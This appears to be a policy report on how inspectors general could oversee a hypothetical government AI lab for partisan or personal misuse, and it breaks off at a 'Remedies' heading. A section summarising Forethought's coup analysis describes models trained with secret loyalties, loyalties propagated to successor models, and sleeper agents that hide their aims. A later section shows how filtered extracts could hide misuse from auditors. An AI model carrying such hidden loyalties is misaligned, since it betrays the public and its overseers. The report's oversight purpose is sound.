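# Could an Inspector General Audit a Government-Run AI Lab? Access Powers, Audit Capacity and the Detection of Partisan or Personal Use

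## What an inspector general does, and what a government AI lab would put before one

An inspector general (IG) heads the internal watchdog office of a US federal agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The office of inspector general (OIG) employs auditors, investigators and lawyers who look for waste, fraud and abuse in the agency's programs. Seventy federal bodies have an IG by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). If the federal government ever ran its own laboratory for frontier AI models, the most capable models of the day, an IG would be the natural official to check whether anyone used them for partisan or personal ends.

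### How the office works

By 1976, congressional investigators had found widespread inefficiency and mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, along with weak audit and investigative units. A House committee recommended putting those units under one official who would report to the secretary and run no programs. Congress created that post the same year, gave the new Department of Energy an IG in 1977, and extended the model to a dozen departments and large agencies through the Inspector General Act of 1978 (the IG Act). The Senate committee behind the Act reasoned that auditors who answer to a program's manager have a conflict of interest when they audit that program.

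The Act, now part of the U.S. Code, puts the IG in an awkward position, largely by design. The president appoints a department's IG with the Senate's consent and "without regard to political affiliation", and the IG works under the "general supervision" of the department's head. But the head may not stop the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, although some agency heads may do so on national security grounds. The IG also has a legal right to the agency's records.

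An IG has no power to give orders. The IG recommends a correction, and the agency's managers decide what to do about it. Any leverage comes from reporting the problem to others. Twice a year the IG writes a report that the agency head must pass to Congress unaltered, though the head may add comments. When the IG reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the head must send that report to Congress within seven days. If the IG has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law, the matter goes to the Attorney General, who is also a presidential appointee, so a referral about misuse by people close to a president could well result in no action.

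OIGs do three kinds of work. An audit examines a whole program, under strict rules about evidence. An evaluation, which some offices call an inspection, takes a narrower subject, such as one facility, under looser rules. An investigation examines the conduct of particular people and can end in dismissal or prosecution. The Department of Veterans Affairs IG used all three on the same complaint, that veterans were waiting too long for care. It audited waiting times across a regional network, inspected access to care at a single facility, and investigated employees who had allegedly manipulated the figures. An AI lab would probably need all three, because proving that an official is guilty takes different evidence from showing that a control is weak.

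The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a separate audit agency that works for Congress, outside the executive branch. It can look across the whole government, whereas an IG normally covers one agency and its contractors. GAO's head, the Comptroller General, sets the auditing standards that IGs must follow, and the law requires IGs to coordinate with GAO to avoid duplicating its work.

Which IG would oversee the AI lab depends on where the lab sits. A lab in the Department of Energy would come under a Senate-confirmed IG who already has a staff. In the Department of Defense, it is less clear which IG would be responsible, because the National Security Agency and three other defence intelligence agencies have their own IGs in addition to the department's. A new freestanding agency would have no IG under the Act until Congress gave it one. If Congress classed it with the smaller boards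 and commissions, the head of the lab would have the power to appoint and remove its IG.

### What the government runs today

This section is extrapolation because, as of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to run a frontier lab. It does use companies' models on a very large scale. The biggest known example is GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform that opened in December 2025 and now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, put its users at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel, about half a million of whom used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, reports a higher figure from another appearance by a top official. Either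 figure is very large compared with anything an OIG normally samples.

According to Harper's account, staff had by then used the platform to build some 100,000 agents, AI systems that carry out many-step work with little supervision. Mazol also said that the department would put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programs. These programs are classified work open only to people individually admitted to it, so an auditor who has not been admitted sees nothing. Everyday use of the platform already touches on oversight, since Pentagon officials have boasted of writing reports to Congress with it (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

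The government did have models of its own. Mazol described "homebrew, bespoke models" from a military research laboratory and elsewhere, which about 80,000 people were using before the companies' products took over. The nearest thing to a government AI lab now is probably the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes it as an effort to double scientific productivity within a decade. It joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI in what the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page calls "a single integrated system". Companies supply much of the material here too. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits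 into the project's consortium.

In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and by July OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting a 5 percent share for US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A 5 percent shareholding would not make a company an agency with an inspector general. Outright nationalization was still only a proposal on October 30, when *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argued for it.

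### The lab as something to audit

Suppose the government set up an AI lab, a federal agency that trains frontier models and runs them for its own officials. Its inspector general would find several things there that no hospital network has.

The first thing a government AI lab would put before an inspector general is the model itself, which exists as weights, the very large set of numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere if they have the hardware. The operator also places a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, ahead of every conversation. An auditor can read a system prompt in a few minutes, and should, because one added sentence there reaches every user at once. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, is harder to inspect because it changes the model's behaviour through the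 weights and leaves no written instructions in the finished model. Fine-tuning and daily use both happen on computing clusters, which are large groups of linked chips. That helps the auditor a little, since somebody has to schedule and pay for the chips that a big job occupies.

The lab's users might be scientists, military officers or political appointees, with very different grounds for using the system. They could have many AI agents working for them, and some may keep acting for months on instructions their owners have forgotten. Contractors would supply chips, software and staff, and perhaps the first model. According to the Congressional Research Service, an IG's authority can extend to contractors, so working for a private company does not by itself exempt someone from an audit.

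In this report, tasking means giving a model work to do, whether by a prompt, a standing instruction, an agent assignment or a training run. The definition covers more than typed questions because an official could misuse a model without typing anything improper, by having a technician fine-tune it.

### Partisan use and personal use

Partisan use means using the lab's models to help or harm a party, candidate or political group. In a clear case, with no plausible agency purpose, a political appointee has an AI agent collect records of an opposing Senate candidate's debts, lawsuits and old speeches, then sends the file to a campaign.

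A press office might ask a model, in October of an election year, to draft a defence of the administration's tariff policy. Explaining policy is a press office's job all year, but the same text would also help a candidate. The request may be worded identically whether its purpose is official or partisan, so an IG would have to check whether the office writes such things in other years, whether the draft mentions candidates or voters, and where the draft went afterwards. Even after those checks, the IG might not know which purpose it served.

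Personal use is use of the models for an official's private benefit, curiosity or grievance. A clear case is an employee who uses a model with access to government files to find a former spouse's new address. A real episode shows how a case can be disputed, although it involved a president and a company's chatbot, and no IG. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump about press reports that he had spent hours talking to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. He had reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026), the letter treats the session as official business whose inputs and outputs belong among the presidential records. Someone else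 could as easily see it as personal use, with Trump trying out a visitor's product.

Ordinary agencies face a similar difficulty. The National Archives expects them to keep AI inputs and results that they rely on in official business, but each agency decides for itself when material from AI use for personal convenience has to be kept too. This is awkward for an IG because the agency under audit would be setting the rule that the audit depends on.

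### Why some researchers fear such use

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives the most developed account of the danger. It points out that even dictators need soldiers to obey and civil servants to process the paperwork, and some of them may refuse. Advanced AI could remove that need if leaders replaced staff with systems loyal to them alone. Even without a coup, such systems could help with surveillance, propaganda and the targeting of political opponents.

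A second danger is a hidden loyalty (Forethought calls it a "secret loyalty"), a concealed tendency, deliberately trained into a model, to favour a particular person or group. The head of an AI project could replace employees with obedient AI systems and instruct them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would do the same to its successors, without any other human knowing. Forethought cites experiments in which researchers made "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Its third worry is exclusive access, where a few officials keep the strongest models for themselves. It recommends, among other things, a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests, and advises against a single centralised project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks.

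Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all of this depended on AI much more capable than the systems of the time. Smaller abuses were already possible, since a model that can draft a report to Congress can also draft an attack on a member of Congress. An IG would be more likely to encounter this sort of case first.

Forethought's later post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, explains why the existing checks might fail. Companies see little of what governments do with their models, since contracts often require zero data retention, meaning the company keeps no copy of the exchanges. Legislatures often lack access and technical capacity. Human refusal would become a weaker check as AI systems took over the work. The post's example of such refusal is South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Making models safer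 in the usual sense does not help, because the problem is a perfectly obedient model serving the wrong person. A government lab would also have no outside company involved, leaving only the government's own account of what happened. Forethought wants government AI use logged and overseen by Congress, special courts and GAO. Its list omits inspectors general, which is odd given that they already have a right to agency records.

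These arguments concern incentives and capabilities, and neither document offers a case of a government AI lab gone wrong. However, elected officials are supposed to direct agencies. A president who wins on a promise to cut regulation may properly have the lab's models look for regulations to cut, and most of the results will please one party and annoy the other. Civil servants who drag their feet provide the friction that Forethought values, but they can obstruct a lawful mandate as well as an unlawful order. An IG who treated every politically useful task as misuse would be taking a side and could fairly be criticized for it.

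An inspector general would need evidence that a tasking served a party or a person in a way that official duties cannot explain. Whether the administration liked the output would not settle this. The evidence might be a few records among many millions, some of them classified, in an agency whose head may not want anyone to look. The question is whether an inspector general could discover such a use, prove it, and make it known.

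## Establishing the legal right to the records

To find misuse of a government AI lab's models, an IG would first need the lab's records, including any that its head would rather keep private. Section 406 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, part of the IG Act, gives IGs a right to those records. Congress first wrote the provision in 1978 with files and ledgers in mind, but its wording is broad and would probably cover most of what an AI lab keeps.

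### What section 406 covers

An IG is authorized to have "timely access to all records, reports, audits, reviews, documents, papers, recommendations ..." that are "available to" the agency and relate to the programs the IG oversees. "Other materials" is a catch-all that should cover a system prompt, a list of fine-tuning jobs, and the task records, which show who gave a model work, under what authority, with which instructions and with what result. The weights are probably "materials" too, although nobody seems to have tested this.

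"Available to" is wider than "owned by". If a cloud company stores the lab's logs and the contract lets the lab download them, those logs are available to the lab, so the IG can demand them from the lab. If the company keeps separate logs that the lab has no right to see, the phrase probably does not cover them, and the IG has to seek them from the company.

The right also covers only the records of the IG's own agency, which would be awkward for a lab that serves the whole government. If a political appointee at the State Department sent the lab a request, the lab's IG could see the lab's copy but could only ask for the State Department emails in which the appointee explained its purpose. The Secretary of State would then have to help "insofar as is practicable", and only where no statute or State Department regulation forbids it. State's own IG has the full right to the emails, so investigating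 a single request could require both IGs.

The right applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The one general exception is a statute that expressly refers to the IG and limits the IG's access. A privacy statute that never mentions inspectors general therefore does not limit access. Neither does an agency regulation or a confidentiality clause in a contract with a chip supplier, because Congress did not enact them. On a plain reading, the same is true of a president's executive order on classified information, although in practice the IG's staff would still need security clearances.

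Grand jury material has its own procedure. (A grand jury hears evidence in secret and decides whether to charge someone.) When an IG asks for such material, the agency's head must notify the Attorney General, who has 15 days to decide. The Attorney General must agree unless disclosure would be likely to do one of the following:

- interfere with an ongoing criminal investigation or prosecution, or with an undercover operation
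- expose a confidential source
- pose a serious threat to national security
- significantly impair the country's trade or economic interests

The Attorney General must tell Congress the reason within 30 days of refusing an IG access to grand jury material. Prosecutors could well use a government AI lab's models to go through testimony, and their prompts would contain such material. If the IG suspected them of building a case against a president's opponent, the Attorney General could refuse access because the case was still open. The Justice Department's own IG is exempt from this procedure and has the ordinary right of access.

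An IG can seek records held outside the government with a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents, data in any medium or physical objects. A federal district court can enforce the subpoena, so a contractor that hosted the lab's models could not simply refuse to hand over its logs. However, an IG may not subpoena a federal agency, and section 406 does not authorize subpoenas for testimony.

When the agency itself refuses, the IG must report this to the agency's head "without delay", and must notify Congress if the material has still not arrived 30 days later. The duty to notify Congress dates from December 23, 2022. It is easy to miss because Congress re-enacted the whole IG Act from an older text four days later, and the duty now appears in a note to section 406 rather than in the section itself. It matters a good deal in cases of partisan or personal use, because the head of the lab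 might be the person under suspicion, or might owe the job to that person, and reporting the refusal to the head would then achieve little beyond a warning.

### The dispute over the word "all"

The IG Act already gave IGs access to "all records" before 2016, but a dispute inside the Justice Department showed that this wording did not guarantee access. Until about 2010, the department's OIG generally received the FBI records it asked for. The FBI's lawyers then objected to handing over wiretap contents, grand jury material, and consumer credit information obtained with national security letters, which are written demands used in counterterrorism and intelligence cases.

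The FBI had a serious argument. Disclosure was restricted by the Wiretap Act for intercepted communications, by Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure for grand jury matters, and by a section of the Fair Credit Reporting Act for the credit information. None of these had an exception specifically for inspectors general, and an employee who disclosed such material unlawfully risked discipline, a civil penalty or a contempt finding, and in some cases prosecution.

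The department put the question to its Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding. It asked in 2011, withdrew the request, and asked again in May 2014. The OIG argued that the IG Act gave it an unqualified right to relevant records regardless of other statutes, and that existing exceptions in the three secrecy laws allowed disclosure to an IG. The Office of Legal Counsel answered on July 20, 2015, in *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015), four and a half years after the FBI's general counsel had set out the bureau's position.

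The Office accepted part of the OIG's second argument, agreeing that the exceptions permitted disclosure in "most, but not all" of the situations in which the OIG might request records. Wiretap contents, for instance, could go to the OIG when that would help officials with law enforcement duties, including the leadership's general supervision of law enforcement. But the Office concluded that the three laws forbade disclosure when a request had little or no connection to law enforcement.

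The Office answered the OIG's main argument with a general rule of statutory interpretation, that a broad grant of access does not normally override a specific, carefully drawn limit on disclosure unless Congress has clearly indicated that it should. The Office found no such indication in the text of the IG Act, and it found signs in the Act's legislative history that Congress had expected statutory limits to apply. It therefore read "all records" to mean all records that no other statute protected.

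This is a respectable reading of the statute, but it was bad for oversight. Under the grand jury rule, an attorney in the department had to decide that disclosure could assist with the attorney's own criminal law enforcement duties, so the IG's access depended on the opinion of the people under review. The rule of interpretation was also general, and any agency with a confidentiality statute could have tried the same argument on its own IG.

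Michael Horowitz, the department's IG, rejected the opinion, and he and CIGIE, the IGs' coordinating council, pressed Congress to change the law. Congress had already tried a quicker remedy by attaching a condition, called a rider, to the department's 2015 appropriations, but the Office concluded in the same opinion that this did not override the secrecy laws either. For 2016 Congress wrote a stricter rider that barred the department from spending money to deny an IG access unless a law expressly named the IG and limited that access. On April 27, 2016 the Office concluded that the department could hand over the protected material while this rider was in force, but the rider would last only as long as the appropriation it belonged to.

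### What Congress settled in 2016, and what it left open

The *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*, enacted on December 16, 2016, made the rider's test permanent and extended it to every IG under the IG Act. In 2015 a secrecy law could block an IG's access because the IG Act did not mention that law. The "notwithstanding" clause in section 406 reversed this presumption, so an IG is now entitled to the records unless the secrecy law mentions the IG. An AI lab would have no legal basis for withholding prompts on the ground that they contained wiretap transcripts or personal data.

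Congress also let IGs compare federal or private databases by computer without the restrictions that apply when other agencies match personal records. An auditor could check the lab's task records against a list of campaign staff, for example. Congress also told IGs to describe in their regular reports any agency attempt to restrict or significantly delay their access. It authorized no extra money for these powers and duties.

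Congress did not define "timely" as a number of days, so an agency that answers every request after four months can deny that it has refused anything. The form of access is also unspecified. When an IG wants direct access, meaning a read-only login to the system, the agency can instead offer a data extract, a copy of selected records that its own staff prepare. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Department of Homeland Security obstruction of OIG work* (2026) describes refusals that were largely disputes over which of these two forms of access the IG would get.

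If an agency flatly refuses to hand over records, the IG cannot subpoena them, and section 406 provides no way to sue the agency. The IG can only report the refusal to the agency head and then to Congress, which may or may not act.

A president might also claim a constitutional privilege over communications with close advisers. Congress can set aside its own statutes, but an agency could argue that no statute can override this privilege. At an AI lab, the dispute would probably arise first over tasks assigned by White House staff.

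### When an agency head may invoke national security

The one exception in section 406 is broader than it looks, because Congress has passed several laws that limit a named IG's access. This report calls these laws the national security bar. At the Department of Homeland Security, section 417 of the U.S. Code puts the IG under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control", rather than the usual general supervision, for any audit or investigation that needs certain sensitive information. This means information about intelligence and counterterrorism, ongoing criminal investigations, undercover operations, confidential sources, the protection of officials, and other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

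The Secretary may stop such an audit, or deny the IG access to the information, if the Secretary decides this is necessary to prevent its disclosure, preserve national security or prevent "a significant impairment to the interests of the United States". The Secretary must give the IG written reasons within seven days. The IG then has 30 days to send Congress a copy and a statement of whether the IG agrees.

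Other agencies have their own versions, which differ in ways that would matter to a lab.

| Agency | Who may invoke the bar | Main grounds | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense (section 408) | Secretary of Defense | Sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, national security investigations, other serious threats | IG informs Congress within 30 days; the Secretary gives Congress reasons within 30 days after that |
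| National Security Agency and three other defence intelligence agencies (section 415) | Secretary of Defense, consulting the Director of National Intelligence | "Vital national security interests" | Secretary gives Congress reasons within 7 days, classified if necessary, and notifies the IG |
| Justice (section 413) | Attorney General | Civil and criminal investigations, undercover operations, sources, intelligence, other serious threats | Written reasons to the IG, who sends Congress a copy within 30 days |
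| Treasury (section 412) | Secretary of the Treasury | Similar to Justice, plus policy deliberations that could move markets | Written notice and reasons |
| Energy (section 421) | Secretary of Energy | Restricted nuclear data, nuclear safeguards information, intelligence and counterintelligence | Written reasons to the IG within 7 days; IG's statement to Congress within 30 days |

The Director of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Director of National Intelligence have comparable powers under separate statutes. Several of these bars expanded in 2016. Agency heads could already stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena, and the Empowerment Act also let them withhold particular information from an IG while allowing the audit to continue. The same Act created the Energy bar, which is the mildest in the table because it lets the Secretary of Energy withhold information but not stop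 an audit.

There is a reasonable case for barring IGs from some records, because some secrets, perhaps including the weights of a frontier model, are dangerous enough that every additional reader is a risk. But these provisions let the agency head impose the bar, with no exception for an audit of the agency head's own conduct. Much of a lab's work on the secret networks would count as "intelligence matters", so a Secretary who had ordered a partisan tasking there could stop the IG from reading the record of it. The Secretary would have to give reasons, but a friendly committee might accept "intelligence" as sufficient.

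The best-documented use of a bar was at the Justice Department in 1998. Its IG, Michael Bromwich, had investigated newspaper allegations that officials had protected cocaine dealers linked to the Contras, the Nicaraguan rebels. *The CIA-Contra-Crack Cocaine Controversy* (1998), from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, recounts that Bromwich signed the report on December 17, 1997 and planned to publish it the next day. But in September the Drug Enforcement Administration had started using Oscar Danilo Blandon, a central figure in the report, as an informant again, and the report described his past help to the government in detail. The IG's office learned that he was an informant again only on December 8. It objected to a delay because much of the detail was already public and waiting would encourage talk of a cover-up.

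Attorney General Janet Reno invoked the bar in a letter of January 23, 1998, then lifted it on July 14 and allowed the report to be released unchanged. Reno (1998), in *CIA Crack Cocaine Report*, explained that she had invoked it to protect an ongoing law enforcement operation, and dated her decision to December.

Reno gave reasons and kept her promise to release the report, so the safeguards worked more or less as Congress intended. But the department itself had created the need for secrecy, almost a year into the IG's investigation. An AI lab could do the same, deliberately or not, by moving a model onto a classified project during an audit.

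Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG, wrote in March 2026 that no Secretary had sent him a notice invoking section 417 in his almost seven years in the post. According to his office, the Secretary had recently asked for a list of all his pending work, including criminal investigations, to consider ending some of it under that section. The department was also refusing him records without invoking the section 417 bar. Informal refusal is more attractive to an agency head because it doesn't require signing a statement of reasons for Congress. It is unclear whether anyone has used the Defense, Treasury or Energy bars, because notices of their use go to congressional committees and may never become public.

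### Which inspector general for a new agency

Which of these rules applied would depend on where Congress put the lab. The White House would be the worst place for oversight. Under U.S. Code section 415, an executive body not on the IG Act's lists must still report each October whether it has set up an IG's office and how it ensures that it is audited. The Executive Office of the President is exempt even from that requirement.

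A lab could instead have its own Senate-confirmed IG, as 33 departments and larger agencies do. That IG would have the full right to records under section 406 and would face no national security bar unless Congress added one. The existing bars apply only to the agencies they name, and under section 418 nothing should be inferred from their absence elsewhere. The drawback is that the president would have to nominate an IG, the Senate would have to confirm the nominee, and the new IG would have to hire a staff. Meanwhile, the lab would already be at work and forming its record-keeping habits.

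Congress could also let the agency appoint its own IG, as 30 smaller bodies do. The IG would have the same right to records, but would be much less independent if appointed by a single director. A board would be better, because removing the IG would then require the written agreement of two-thirds of its members.

An intelligence-style IG would suit a lab that did mostly secret work. The Central Intelligence Agency's IG and the intelligence community's IG work under their own statutes, outside the IG Act. Their staffs already hold high clearances and are used to reporting to committees that meet in private. The drawback is that a Secretary or director can block the IG's work by citing "vital national security interests", and the reasons are classified. Few people outside the intelligence committees would learn of the block.

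The remaining option is to put the lab inside a department and leave oversight to that department's IG. This is the quickest option because the office already exists and can request records on the first day. The legal bar on the IG's work would be the mildest if the lab were in Energy, but one of the broadest if it were in Defense.

If Congress put the lab outside the department but had the department's IG cover it, it would need to define the IG's scope carefully. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Transportation Department's IG also covers the National Transportation Safety Board, but only its finances, property and business operations. An IG with that mandate at an AI lab could audit its spending but might never see a prompt. By contrast, the IG's office for the foreign aid agency USAID has continued to oversee aid money since the State Department took over managing it,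 so a lab's director could not count on escaping an IG by reorganizing.

For catching partisan use, the best start looks like placing the lab in the Energy Department under that department's existing IG. A Senate-confirmed IG for the lab itself seems the better permanent arrangement. If Congress created a department of AI, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 proposes, section 406 would apply only if Congress also added the department to the IG Act's list. Otherwise, the bill would need to include an equivalent right to records.

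### Wording that would close the gaps

A few sentences in the law establishing the lab would close most of these gaps. They could define the lab's "materials" to include weights, system prompts, training data, fine-tuning jobs, task records and computing cluster schedules, whether the lab or a contractor holds them. That would settle what "other materials" and "available to" mean. The law could also let the IG choose between direct access and a data extract, and replace "timely" with a deadline, perhaps ten working days. To address security concerns, the IG's staff could examine the weights only on the lab's own machines and take no copies.

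The statute would need a separate provision for other agencies that use the lab's models, because the lab's IG can currently only ask them for help. Congress could require each agency, as a condition of using the lab, to give the lab's IG the records that explain each task it gives the lab.

If Congress wanted a national security bar, it could write a narrow one, as it has before. The Federal Reserve's IG works under the Treasury's version with four of its six grounds removed, including those for intelligence and criminal investigations. For an AI lab, the bar might cover named records rather than whole audits and lapse after 60 days unless the head renewed it. The head would have to send reasons to the IG and Congress at the same time. The bar should not apply when the IG is investigating partisan or personal use by the head, or by anyone with power to dismiss the head.

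Enforcement is the hardest part to draft. Congress could let the IG ask a district court to order the lab to comply, but judges may be reluctant to settle a dispute between two officials of the same executive branch, and a president would probably object that only the president can resolve it. A permanent version of the 2016 rider would avoid that problem. If no money could be spent on denying the IG access, an official who blocked a request would be misspending public funds. The Justice Department's lawyers have accepted similar wording once before.

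## Getting into the systems when the agency resists

An IG with a clear legal right to records still depends on agency staff to grant access to the systems that hold them. The largest recent dispute over such access was at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). On March 2, 2026, its IG, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work, and his office attached a list of 11 denials. Nearly all concerned databases or secret programs, where an AI lab would also keep the most important evidence.

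### Eleven denials at Homeland Security

In two cases the department took away access that the OIG already had. For about ten years the OIG had used the Enforcement Integrated Database of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for audits and to choose what to audit next. ICE ended that access on November 19, 2025, at the request of Customs and Border Protection, another part of the department. In September the department had ended investigators' standing access to a system that records which employees and contractors are eligible to see classified information. Investigators then had to request files case by case, so the people handling a request could learn who was under investigation.

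In five more cases the OIG asked for direct access to a system and did not get it. The systems held data on border crossings, airline passengers, and immigration arrests and detentions. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) supplied extracts from its passenger database, but the OIG could not validate them. Customs and Border Protection offered only "predefined extracts" from its immigration portal, which prevented the OIG from looking for new trends as they appeared.

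Two denials involved a database of counterintelligence cases run by the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis. The OIG wanted it for an audit of the office's own counterintelligence investigations and for a criminal investigation that another law enforcement agency had asked it to join. For the criminal case, the department proposed conditions that would have required the OIG to describe the investigation to people with no need to know, some of whom might have had links to the suspects. Anyone who learned the details could also become a trial witness. In July 2025 the department promised access if the Director of National Intelligence authorized it. The OIG obtained the authorization on September 5, but the intelligence office still refused.

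The last two denials concerned compartmented programs. Access to such a program requires a briefing called an indoctrination, which the Office of Intelligence and Analysis normally conducts for DHS staff once the agency that owns the program has approved them. One program held intelligence relevant to an OIG review of how the Secret Service handles threats, begun after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The owner approved Cuffari, but the Office of Intelligence and Analysis has refused since September 2025 to brief him. It also refused to brief OIG staff whom a different intelligence agency had approved for access in a criminal investigation.

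An IG can also be given access that is too narrow to be useful. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department raised the classification of a key finding from the TSA's red team testing, in which testers play the attacker, to Top Secret and limited it to 13 people, two of whom worked for the OIG. Anyone else needed the Secretary's written permission. A similar limit at an AI lab might let an IG read about misuse but not assign an analyst to investigate it.

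### The department's side

Kristi Noem, then the Secretary, denied blocking anything when a House committee asked her about the letter on March 4. According to QOSHE's *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he's been 'systematically obstructed'* (2026), a copy of a report from The Hill, she said Cuffari wanted "unfettered access to every single thing in the department". She said he could see anything once he supplied a "scoping memo" describing what an inquiry covered. The department then told The Hill that it required such a memo for classified databases because readers must have a need to know and other intelligence agencies own much of the information.

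Its general counsel, James Percival, had argued this more fully in a letter of January 30. He asked the OIG to justify its requests further, under a framework of "six distinct variables", and suggested that it tended to go on "fishing expeditions". He also said the OIG was seeking "continuous, unlimited, and real time access" to every system. Cuffari answered that he had never asked for such access, that the six variables did not come from the IG Act, and that Percival had cited no statute limiting an IG's access. He added that the OIG already gives the relevant part of the department written notice of each audit's subject, scope and objective.

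The need for secrecy explains only part of the list. The department is right that classified information needs some control over who reads it, and a counterintelligence database may name people who do not know they are under suspicion. But the Director of National Intelligence had authorized access to that database, the owners of the two compartmented programs had approved the OIG's people, and several of the other systems held immigration data. Mark Greenblatt, a former IG of the Interior Department, told The Hill that in five years he had never given his department a scoping memo for an investigation.

 

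Cuffari gave too little weight to the charge of fishing. Four of the 11 entries mention the OIG's risk analysis or risk assessments, in which staff look through data to decide what to investigate, and a critic could fairly call that fishing. The IG Act allows it, because the records only have to relate to the agency's programs. An IG looking for partisan use at an AI lab would have to work the same way, since nobody would know beforehand which of several million taskings were improper. If the lab's lawyers could insist on a named suspect first, the IG could pursue only misuse that somebody had already reported.

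Percival had asked, on Noem's behalf, for the list of all the OIG's pending cases. He said she needed it to judge whether she should ever invoke the national security bar, and that neither of them had tried to halt an investigation. Duckworth, a Democratic senator, complained to Noem that the general counsel had reminded the OIG of that power in at least one email. In an article posted by Senator Duckworth's office (2026), she applies Percival's phrase to his own request, calling it an "invasive fishing expedition". The OIG already publishes much of its audit work, as in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS OIG Oversight Reviews of DHS Immigration Enforcement Programs* (2026), but it neither confirms nor denies criminal investigations, so the criminal cases would have been the main new information on Percival's list. With a list like that, the director of an AI lab would know whether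 the IG was investigating them.

### Under the new secretary

Noem had left office by March 25, when Welch and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, asked Cuffari whether the refusals had affected any inquiry into her approval of no-bid advertising contracts. The previous November, Welch had asked for an investigation of the $220 million campaign. Zimmermann, in *Mullin plans to cooperate with IG investigation of Lewandowski*, reported that Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, had promised to do "everything that's required of me by law" in the IG's investigation of Corey Lewandowski, a Noem aide. The Daily Beast later reported that Mullin had encouraged staff to cooperate with the IG. In *Warner Demands DHS Accountability* (2026), published by his office on April 14, Senator Mark Warner asked Mullin not to let subordinates obstruct the OIG.

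As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported that the department has restored the two revoked logins or completed the briefings. Cuffari was still in his post on November 22, when Senator Warren's office (2026) pressed him in a letter to investigate missing records in ICE's system for locating detainees. According to Scripps News' *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts to officer training, watchdog finds* (2026), his office reported on December 2 that the department had moved too quickly to hire and train deportation officers. That audit was on the OIG's February list, so it survived both the change of secretary and a lapse in funding. It probably relied mainly on personnel and training records, though, so it is weak evidence about access to the databases.

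### Privilege claims at the Education Department

The Education Department resisted its IG in 2025 without mentioning national security. That April, after large workforce changes, its OIG began a series of reviews of the department's programs. On May 23 the Education Department Office of Inspector General (2025) told Congress that the department had refused most of its requests for documents and information. In several instances the department had called the material "deliberative information and the subject of ongoing administrative and court litigation". Deliberative information is internal discussion before a decision, which agencies can often keep from outsiders. René Rocque, the acting IG, replied that neither reason applied to the OIG because it is part of the department.

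Agencies have resisted their IGs' requests for access before. CIGIE (2015) complained that the Peace Corps and the Chemical Safety Board had claimed common law privileges against their own IGs. Commerce Department lawyers feared that disclosure might violate another statute, and the IG could not complete an audit. The 2016 Empowerment Act dealt with conflicting statutes, but an agency can still assert a privilege and wait for the IG to object.

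At an AI lab, these two claims could cover many records. Almost any prompt a political appointee writes while working on a policy is deliberative, and a lab could easily have lawsuits pending over its training data. The appointees' records would be among the easiest to withhold on these grounds, and an IG looking for partisan use would need them most.

### Why an extract cannot prove that it is complete

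Suppose a government AI lab logs 4,000,000 taskings in October of an election year, and the IG asks for all of them. The lab's data staff write a query that selects only records with an employee number in the "requested by" field, because the others look to them like machine noise. The query omits 900,000 taskings that AI agents or scheduled jobs started. These include 248 runs of an agent that an appointee's aide set up in August to search for an opposing Senate candidate's debts and lawsuits eight times a night.

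The IG receives 3,100,000 genuine records. Her staff pick 500 at random, ask to see the originals, and find that all 500 match. This is good evidence that the extract is accurate, but the 248 runs could not be picked because they were not in it. To test for completeness, the auditors have to choose records in the live system and look for them in the extract. The filter dropped 22.5 percent of the records, so even 20 records chosen at random from the live system would expose it more than 99 times in 100 (the chance that all 20 are in the extract is 0.775 to the power of 20, or about 0.6 percent).

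A dishonest filter would be narrower. If someone removed only the 248 runs, a random sample of 500 from the live system would miss the gap about 97 percent of the time. The auditors would then need to compare all the record numbers in the live system with those in the extract. A computer can do this quickly, but the auditors would have to get the live system's list without going through the people who made the extract.

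An OIG without a login can still read the query, watch the staff run it, and compare the total with an outside figure, such as a contractor's bill for computing time. These checks would probably catch the careless filter in the example, but they would be much less likely to catch an administrator who had moved the 248 records to another table before the auditors arrived. Even with a login, auditors can see only what the lab recorded and kept.

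### Remedies, in order

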